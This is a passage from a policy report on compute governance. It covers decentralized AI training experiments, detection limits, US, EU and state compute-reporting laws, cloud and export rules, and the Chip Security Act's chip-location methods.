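Monitoring the use of AI models exposes the medical, legal and personal questions people ask them, whereas monitoring training mostly exposes a company's secrets. A regulator with access to those questions could learn far more about a person than from bank records. Ansari compares such monitoring to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow it in the detail that enforcement requires.

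One possible solution is to process questions inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The enclave could give a regulator proof that a particular model and safety filter had processed a question, without revealing the question. Cloud companies already rent out such hardware, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offered it for requests to its models. Ansari thinks they could within two to three years if a regulator required it. Even then, the regulator would learn only that the filter had run, and would have to trust that it catches dangerous requests.

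Regulators can also protect confidential information by collecting less data. Rahman and Tajdari determined whether a chip was training using only readings such as power and temperature, without seeing the model or its data. More detailed measurements weaken this protection. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers recovered a model's weights from physical signals, or reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Ansari lists logging the same kind of records as a possible way to classify what a model is being used for.

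## Experiments in training with scattered or smaller clusters

Frontier developers train their models on very large, tightly connected clusters, and the argument that training can be traced assumes this. Researchers are finding ways for distant groups of chips to train a model together over slow connections. Better algorithms are also reducing the total compute needed to reach a given ability. These changes affect monitoring differently, because scattering the chips only makes each site smaller, while better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed.

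### Why the chips usually sit together

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes different examples. The groups combine their proposed changes to the weights about once a second, and none can start the next step until all have finished. A big model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips within a group also pass intermediate results to one another throughout each step.

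Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that training one model across many chips takes links of hundreds of gigabits per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Because every chip waits for the slowest, a single fault can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days.

Home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links in a cluster. In an example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), exchanging one update for a model the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

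### Synchronising less often

At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, greatly reduced the communication. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method works in rounds:

1. Each group of chips receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. The groups train separately for up to several hundred steps, using fast links only inside each group.
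3. Each group compares its new weights with the ones it started from.
4. The groups average these differences and use the result to update the shared model, which is the starting point for the next round.

With eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

The method makes training less efficient because the copies drift apart between updates, and they drift further when there are more groups. Epoch AI calculates from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that a developer using eight groups instead of one would need 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result. Simply extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six.

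Later versions also send less data in each exchange. Groups of chips can send less precise numbers, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. They can also send one part of the model at a time while training continues.

Google's newest version does not wait for slow groups of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready. Eight groups trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. The method also worked when the groups had different generations of Google's chips. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. The results reported for 1.2 million chips came from simulating the failures of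 a cluster that size on only thousands of real chips.

Another approach is to divide the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes its results to the next. Machines with little memory can then take part, but they have to communicate during every training step. Developers make this possible over the internet by compressing the results 60- to 100-fold.

### The largest runs so far

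Orion-100B has the most parameters of any model in these experiments, but its training run used the least compute. *Orion-100B*, by Cruz, describes how the company Macrocosmos split the 100-billion-parameter model among 48 A100s in five American data centres. The chips trained at about 65% of the speed of a conventional cluster, and synchronisation took up another 18% of the time. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At the speed the run reached, a trillion tokens would have taken more than three years. The run therefore showed that the technique works but did not produce a useful model.

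In 2026, Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The training ran for 40 days on machines from 330 contributors, most of whom used consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have, and the model learned almost as well as it would have on such a cluster.

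The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Training used up to 14 servers, with 112 H100s in total. The servers worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for about 8 minutes. INTELLECT-1 was similar on Epoch AI's measure of ability to a model from the same period trained with about the same compute, which suggests that scattering the chips did little to reduce the model's ability.

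Its successor, INTELLECT-2, applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated the model's practice attempts, using about four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights. The generating machines can use a version of the model a few updates old, so they keep working while new weights arrive. Although this stage of training suits scattered chips, Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

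Another company, Nous Research, trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes this as the largest distributed training run yet, but announces a move "from provability to performance". The model had scored 24% on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run by compute, which trained the model of the same name on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. On average, 17 contributors took part at a time, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They synchronised every 30 steps and compressed each exchange more than 146-fold, which kept the chips computing 94.5% of the time. The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, but took 57%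 as much compute to train. Some of that saving probably comes from better data.

The table compares these runs with the example frontier run of 5×10^26 FLOP, with compute calculated as 6 operations per parameter per token. The efficiency figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the runs.

| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Fraction of frontier run | Participants | Connection | Efficiency |
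|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7×10^20 | 1/760,000 | 48 A100s in five data centres | About 900 Mb/s up, 1,300 down | 65% of normal speed between synchronisations |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 1/19,000 | 330 contributors | Hundreds of Mb/s | 63% of an H100 cluster's |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 3×10^22 | 1/17,000 | Eight groups of Google chips | 1/100 of usual bandwidth | Nearly equal test scores |
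| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | 1/8,000 | Up to 14 servers | Internet | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | 1/1,000 | About 17 servers at a time | 110 Mb/s up, 500 down | 94.5% of time spent computing |

Even the largest of these runs would have been hard to spot if all its hardware had been in one building. Covenant-72B accepted updates from at most 20 contributors at once. Twenty servers with eight B200s each would draw about a third of a megawatt, less than the smallest data centre that Clymer's satellite classifier missed. The experiments show that scattered training works, but nobody has yet used it for a run that would have been easy to spot in one place.

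The runs were also easy to find because their organisers recruited in public. Covenant-72B's contributors registered on a public blockchain that paid them for useful work, and exchanged updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. Pluralis published a live dashboard and ran a program that controlled which machines could join. An authority that wanted to stop such a run would know whom to contact. A secret project could not advertise for contributors, so it would have to buy or rent the chips itself.

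### How far the approach could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks slow connections will not prevent much larger decentralised runs, but doubts that organisers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

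Epoch AI estimates, based on two earlier networks, that decentralised training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to the runs behind the leading models of 2023 and 2024. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and an AI network of that value could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. The owners of Bitcoin machines earn money from them, so the high end of the estimate depends on decentralised training becoming profitable.

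Compute for the largest decentralized training runs has grown more slowly recently. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their technical reports appeared 15 months apart. This is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than that of frontier training runs. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that decentralized training is catching up.

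### Companies that link their own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large AI companies, which spread training across linked clusters, from community projects, which have no central point of control. Each of a company's sites can contain tens of thousands of chips, and the company can connect the sites with its own fibre-optic cables instead of the public internet.

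The main reason to spread training across sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that even as the United States adds capacity, five gigawatts is difficult to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Meta's Prometheus, the cluster behind its Muse models, fits that expectation. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster as "gigawatt-scale".

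Suppliers are already preparing for training across regions. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centres in different regions. Training methods that need less communication could also help within a single site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, moving data would make training runs limited to three months inefficient above 2×10^28 FLOP. That is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

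These projects contradict the claim that a frontier run needs one site, but they barely weaken monitoring. If a 10-gigawatt run were split evenly across a dozen sites, each would draw about 800 megawatts, four times as much as the example cluster, and satellite analysts already find much smaller sites. The analysts would have more trouble telling whether the sites were training the same model. An authority that measured training compute one building at a time could underestimate the run by a factor of twelve.

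### Better algorithms and a fixed detection limit

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

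This affects any method that can find only clusters above a certain size. Clymer's classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, and the example frontier run would draw six times that, 60 megawatts, on GB200 servers. The table shows how long algorithmic progress alone would take to reduce the power needed to train an equally capable model to 10 megawatts, and to 3 megawatts, the power of the cluster that could train the trillion-parameter model.

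| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Time to reach 10 MW | Time to reach 3 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 13 months | 22 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 21 months | 35 months |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 36 months | 61 months |

More efficient chips would shorten these times, but the rate of algorithmic progress may depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, traced most of the gains from that period to changes that help more in larger training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower. Both studies cover only the main phase of training, so they leave out gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages.

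Sastry and colleagues expected the best models to keep coming from the largest clusters, and a developer can use the compute saved by better algorithms to train a more capable model. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the central estimate of algorithmic progress. However, this argument depends on companies continuing to make their training runs larger, and by September 2026 no published estimate of a model's training compute had exceeded the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

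A detection limit gives only temporary protection against an ability that is dangerous in itself. At the central rate, an authority that could find every 10-megawatt site would have a little under two years after the first frontier run before someone could repeat it in a site below the limit. The authority could use that time to prepare defences, but it would have less if the developer released the weights or someone stole them. Epoch AI estimates that a gaming card can run models matching the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, which suggests that people may often be able to download a similar ability before they can train it in a small cluster.

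### Which evidence survives

Scattering a training run leaves a different amount of evidence than using better algorithms to reduce its compute. The first row of the next table shows the 60-megawatt version of the example run. The second row shows that run divided among eight sites, with the 50% extra compute that Epoch AI estimates for eight groups. The third shows it at one site, assuming that better algorithms have cut the compute to a sixth.

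| Version of the run | Chips | Power per site | Total power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 29,000 | 60 MW | 60 MW | $2.3 billion |
| Eight sites | 43,500 | 11 MW | 91 MW | $3.5 billion |
| One site, one-sixth of the compute | 4,800 | 10 MW | 10 MW | $0.4 billion |

Scattering a cluster mainly makes satellite images less useful for finding it. All eight sites could easily be missing from Epoch AI's database, which still lacks many sites below 100 megawatts. Electricity records also become less useful, because 11-megawatt customers are much more common than 60-megawatt ones. The training pulse might still show up at each site, since the chips within a group still work in step.

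Chip counts and financial records lose much less of their usefulness for detection when a run is scattered. The scattered run needs 50% more chips and money than the original, and the seller has the same records of those chips whether they go to one address or eight. A buyer could make the records harder to connect by dividing the purchases among several companies, but could also do that with a single site.

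Algorithmic progress weakens every kind of evidence because a training run needs fewer chips, less power and less money. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites would fail first, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Tracking each new chip from the factory does not depend on cluster size in the same way, but it becomes more expensive as more people become able to break the rules. Stealing enough chips in transit would also become easier. If tracking worked for every new chip, an authority would need to search only for chips that were already in use when tracking began.

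Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI chips, which leaves out the consumer cards that did most of the computation for Pluralis-8B. Completing the example frontier run in 100 days would require a network about 6,600 times as fast as the one used for Pluralis-8B. With similar machines, that could require up to two million contributors, even if efficiency did not fall as the network grew.

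## Laws and bills on reporting and tracking compute

An undeclared cluster is a violation only if its owner was required to declare it. The United States introduced such a requirement in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. Some energy rules would still reveal large sites, but no federal law currently requires owners to report a cluster because of its computing power. Other laws and bills set requirements concerning training runs, cloud customers or exported chips.

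### Clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make owners of large computing clusters report them. The duty covered any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster. The owner had to disclose where it was and how much computing power it had. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met all of these conditions:

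- It had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected its machines "transitively".
- The machines were all in a single data centre.

The order did not specify which number format to use when measuring its limit of 10^20 operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, about 100,000 H100s reach that speed at peak, drawing 145 megawatts. With 8-bit numbers, 50,000 H100s reach it, as do 20,000 of the newer GPUs in GB200 servers, which draw only 42 megawatts. The 60-megawatt version of the example frontier cluster has 29,000 of these newer GPUs, so it is above the limit in 8-bit operations and below it in 16-bit operations.

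"Transitively" means that machines belong to one cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct cable between them. This condition left out servers that merely share a building. The single-site condition was easier to exploit, because a company could have split a cluster between two neighbouring data centres, each below the limit, and connected them with its own fibre.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the limit would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. About 29,000 H100s, well below the cluster limit, could do the same run in 100 days. The order separately required developers to report training runs of that size, but the government would have depended on developers to declare them.

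In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule dropped the single-site condition, so a company would have had to count linked buildings together. It also raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. Nvidia's standard H100 servers have 400-gigabit links, so this change would have exempted clusters with slower networks but not a typical frontier cluster. But methods such as DiLoCo let sites train together over much slower connections. If the example run were split this way among eight sites, each would have only about a quarter of the computing speed that triggers reporting.

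Under the proposal, companies would have told BIS every quarter about large clusters and training runs planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. Six months' notice would have given a regulator time to act before the weights existed. The listed topics were mostly about models: training plans, who holds the weights, how the company protects them and what safety tests found. The list did not mention where clusters were located, although BIS could have asked.

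BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, each would spend an average of about two months of one person's work a year.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule went no further. The order's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. A later president could therefore restore the requirement without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

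A reporting duty alone would not reveal a cluster whose owner is willing to lie. But it would give satellite images and electricity records a legal use they now lack. An analyst who used them to find an undeclared 145-megawatt AI site would have evidence of an offence.

### Training runs

Executive Order 14110 also applied to companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the government about their plans, their ownership of the weights, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

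On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers of such models. Their answers are confidential. The companies may have had few finished models to declare, since BIS noted that the threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, the year the reporting duty ended.

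The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and keep technical documentation for the authorities that includes the compute used in training. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the documentation is not public.

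California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and reuses the 10^26 threshold. Developers above it must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, has similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws use compute to determine which developers must comply, but neither requires them to report their compute or where their chips are.

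The table shows the smallest H100 cluster that could reach each threshold, assuming 16-bit numbers and, for training runs, 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed | IT power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 145 MW | Revoked |
| US order, training runs | 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 42 MW | Revoked |
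| US order, biological models | 10^23 operations | 29 | 0.04 MW | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 MW | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 42 MW | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 42 MW | In force from January 2027 |

A training run at the American thresholds needs a site that outsiders have a good chance of finding. A run at the European threshold needs about 4 megawatts, and no one has tested Clymer's satellite classifier on sites of that size. Renting the chips would cost about $14 million. The EU can still expect reports from companies that sell openly in Europe, but it could not count on physical evidence to reveal a company that did not report. Physical evidence would be useless for biological models, because four servers are enough to train one.

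Training the trillion-parameter model takes 7.2×10^24 operations, which is below every threshold for general-purpose models (72% of the European one and 7% of the American ones). A developer could therefore train it openly without having to file any of the reports described here.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer, compares three broader proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. These provisions govern models, and none requires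 reporting of clusters or chip purchases. Evaluators inside a company would probably learn a lot about its training runs, but the regulator could place them only at companies it already knew about.

### Cloud customers

A developer that rents its chips may not own a cluster to report. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim therefore proposed a know-your-customer rule for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. According to Ansari, their proposal treats access to cloud computing much as anti-money-laundering law treats access to banks. In later work, Heim and others proposed that cloud companies secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce the rules.

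The idea suits large training runs because the customers are few and each commits to a long job. At the 2024 rental price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $135 million, and no cloud company would accept an order that large from a stranger without asking questions. Ansari points out that inference requests are small and extremely numerous, and that programs generate many of them automatically. A check designed for a few big contracts therefore does not transfer easily to inference.

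Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to draft a similar reporting rule for foreign customers. American cloud companies would have had to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own definition, a model met this description if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's size, networking and location conditions. The same training run done more slowly on a cluster below the size threshold would not have counted.

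The order also covered resellers, which are a common way to hide the real customer. American companies could have supplied a foreign reseller only if it reported its own customers' large training runs. The reseller would also have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and keep records of names, addresses, payment sources and the IP addresses customers logged in from. Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when the order was revoked a year later.

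Because the draft applied to foreign persons, a foreign customer could have avoided it by renting the chips through an American shell company. A customer could also have divided the work among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw a reportable run. Only someone with all the companies' records could have noticed this.

Congress is now considering a more direct control. Export rules traditionally apply to shipping chips abroad, so a Chinese company can legally rent chips in another country that it could not buy. The annual defence bill published on 8 December 2026 would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, which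 suggests how much computing the requirement could affect. Its reach will depend on the smallest rental that needs a licence. Eight H100s cost about $16 an hour to rent and can run the trillion-parameter model, but requiring a licence for every rental of that size would cover a lot of ordinary business.

### Rules based on the number of chips exported

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, as described in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, divided countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that each country in the middle tier, which covered most of the world, could import. The cap could rise if cloud companies met security standards and agreed to strict reporting, or if the country made an agreement with the United States. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold. Customs and sales records could have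 helped enforce the cap on chips, but not the limit on weights.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in spring 2025. A replacement drafted in early 2026 would have linked export licences to how much computing power the buyer planned to install, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft treated shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs as relatively modest. About 420 of the slightly older GB200 GPUs could train the trillion-parameter model in 100 days with 8-bit numbers, so the lowest tier would have allowed more than twice the hardware needed. The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system in March 2026, and an official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

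### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would have chips tracked after export rather than limit their number. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version of the text as an addition to the defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. Commerce may choose among several methods and vary them by region and company:

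- **Inspection.** Someone visits the approved site periodically and audits or counts the chips.
- **Attestation.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another company Commerce considers reliable confirms that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous, secure control of them.
- **Timed signals.** The chip answers a message from a trusted server, and the delay shows how far away it can be.

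Commerce can also approve other mechanisms that show "with significant confidence" where a chip has not gone.

The alleged Supermicro scheme is a useful test of these methods because an inspector who only counted boxes would have accepted its replica servers. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which gives cheaters time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound, and Shavit's scheme for checking training runs uses random sampling for the same reason.

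Attestation suits a cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad. It would work less well for a server maker such as Supermicro, which gives up control of its products when it sells them. Attestation also shows only that the chips are in the right place. An attestation by Oracle for chips in Malaysia would not reveal that ByteDance was using them.

Timed signals would have exposed the replicas, because a box without a working chip cannot answer. The method works as follows. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the time taken. Since no signal travels faster than light:

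maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would raise this limit to 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

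A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so cheating can only make the chip look further away. The main exception is that someone who extracted the chip's key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. A more common problem is that a legitimate chip may fail the test because its data centre has a slow connection, so the method needs landmarks fairly near the customers. The test also locates the chip only at that moment, and does not show whether it is training a model or running one.

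A smuggled chip can also stay offline. The version the committee approved in March would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when the chip was offline. Under Huizenga's June text, the regulations "may" include this duty. Without such reports, a company could know that thousands of its chips had stopped responding, and BIS might not know.

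The text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it. The record would also help domestic enforcement, since an investigator could see that several small buyers had sent their chips to one address.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The remark comes from Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's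 Doubts* (2026).

Foster wants the bill to pass, and said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But other evidence also suggests that chips can be located. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could show which country each chip is in. Because using the tool is optional, it would not stop a dishonest customer, so the remaining difficulty is making location reports compulsory and hard to fake. The association's objection cannot apply to the whole bill, since companies already audit warehouses and sign attestations.

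The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, costing $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports. Their listed tasks do not include visiting data centres, so companies and their auditors would probably do most of the checking. Relying on auditors is a weakness if they are as "friendly" as the one in the Supermicro indictment. The budget office also expected very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

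Rehman also objects to the bill's timeline. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, while the committee's version allows a year. If the June deadlines stay in the bill and the president signs it in December 2026, exporters might not need mechanisms until December 2027. Commerce would have until late 2028 to assess improved versions and could take another two years to require them. The rules would cover chips already abroad only if someone moved or resold them. Nvidia's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI expects to reach 23 million H100-equivalents, could therefore be in use before the first requirement applies.

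The bill exempts chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. It is an anti-smuggling measure and would not give the government a count of the chips at American AI companies.

### The defence bill

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the defence bill shortly before the committee questioned Jensen Huang. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final text of the bill, published on 8 December, contains the act and two other controls on technology for China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking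 equipment.

Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the measures within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, supported by the White House, that removed a related proposal, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill. This time, the accusations against Megaspeed and the questions about Huang's conduct had increased support for the measures in both parties.

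The Senate also passed a whistleblower bill in May 2026 that would encourage insiders to come forward. A report from compliance staff who have doubts, like those at Supermicro, could reach investigators months before a prosecution.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues that compute is a poor guide to a model's risk. In Ansari's account of this argument, the relationship between the two is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more danger. Much also depends on how people use a model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos make a more practical criticism. They describe four ways for a developer to build a very capable model while staying below a training threshold:

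1. Fine-tune a smaller model that already exists.
2. Reuse parts of existing models.
3. Expand a trained model into a larger one.
4. Let the model use more computation on each answer.

Lawmakers can reduce the first three problems by counting all the compute that went into a model. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's law mentions fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

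Extra computation on each answer is harder to address because it happens after training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. About 290 H100s could do the smaller run in 100 days, drawing 0.4 megawatts. None of the threshold rules that Ansari compares imposes a duty based on inference.

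Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take only about 4×10^24, which is below the European threshold and the American ones. Their fastest and slowest rates give about 5×10^23 and 1.6×10^25 operations.

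Governments can lower a reporting threshold, but the rules would then cover many more developers. A run of 4×10^24 operations would cost about $5 million in rented chips, which many medium-sized companies and some universities could afford. They might all have to file reports just so that the rules cover a few models that matter.

Defenders of thresholds reply that they are meant as a first filter. Ansari accepts them for this purpose despite the criticism, and other researchers covered in that survey would combine them with tests of what models can do and monitoring after release. Thresholds are useful at this stage because developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. This is a good reason to use a threshold to decide which models to examine further, but a weaker reason to treat every model below it as safe, particularly when a well-known method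 can move a model across the threshold.

### Spies, security holes and smaller companies

A government that collects reports on frontier AI creates a target for foreign intelligence services. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of compute governance, and BIS called the information it proposed to collect "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act restricts publication of companies' answers, but this does not prevent hackers from stealing them.

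The danger depends on what the reports contain. The location and approximate power of the largest clusters are often public, so a spy would learn fairly little from a register of them. A spy would gain far more from descriptions of how a company guards its weights or from test results showing what a model can do. BIS proposed asking about both. A government worried about theft could collect the cluster data routinely and examine the sensitive material at the company's offices, without keeping a copy.

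Tracking features in chips raise a different security concern, because any function that answers outside messages gives attackers another place to look for flaws. A remote off-switch could let an attacker disable a whole data centre. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require off-switches, limits on where a chip will work, hardware changes or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's security. This wording does not ban such features. The text does allow inspections instead of tracking features, which would suit a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security. Commerce would also have to study whether any improved mechanisms introduced new vulnerabilities.

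The remaining objection is that regulation helps large companies, which can afford lawyers, and keeps out smaller competitors. Sastry and colleagues share the concern about concentrated power and recommend exempting small-scale computing. The reporting rules so far mostly do this. BIS described every company above its thresholds as a well-resourced technology company, and California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue over $500 million. A revenue threshold is a convenient way to protect start-ups, but it could miss a secret project that has no revenue.

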